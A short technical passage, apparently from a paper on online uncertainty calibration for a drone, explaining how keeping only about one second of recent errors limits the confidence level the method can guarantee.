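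Fast recalibration also limits the confidence level the method can guarantee. In the simulations, coverage was poor at first and reached its target only after about ten seconds of data. On the real drone, the method kept at most 120 recent errors, about one second of flight. Even if all of them count equally, 120 errors cannot support a level above 120/121, or 99.2%. A level of 99.9% would require at least 999 errors, or more than eight seconds of flight without updating the network, and the wind may change in that time.
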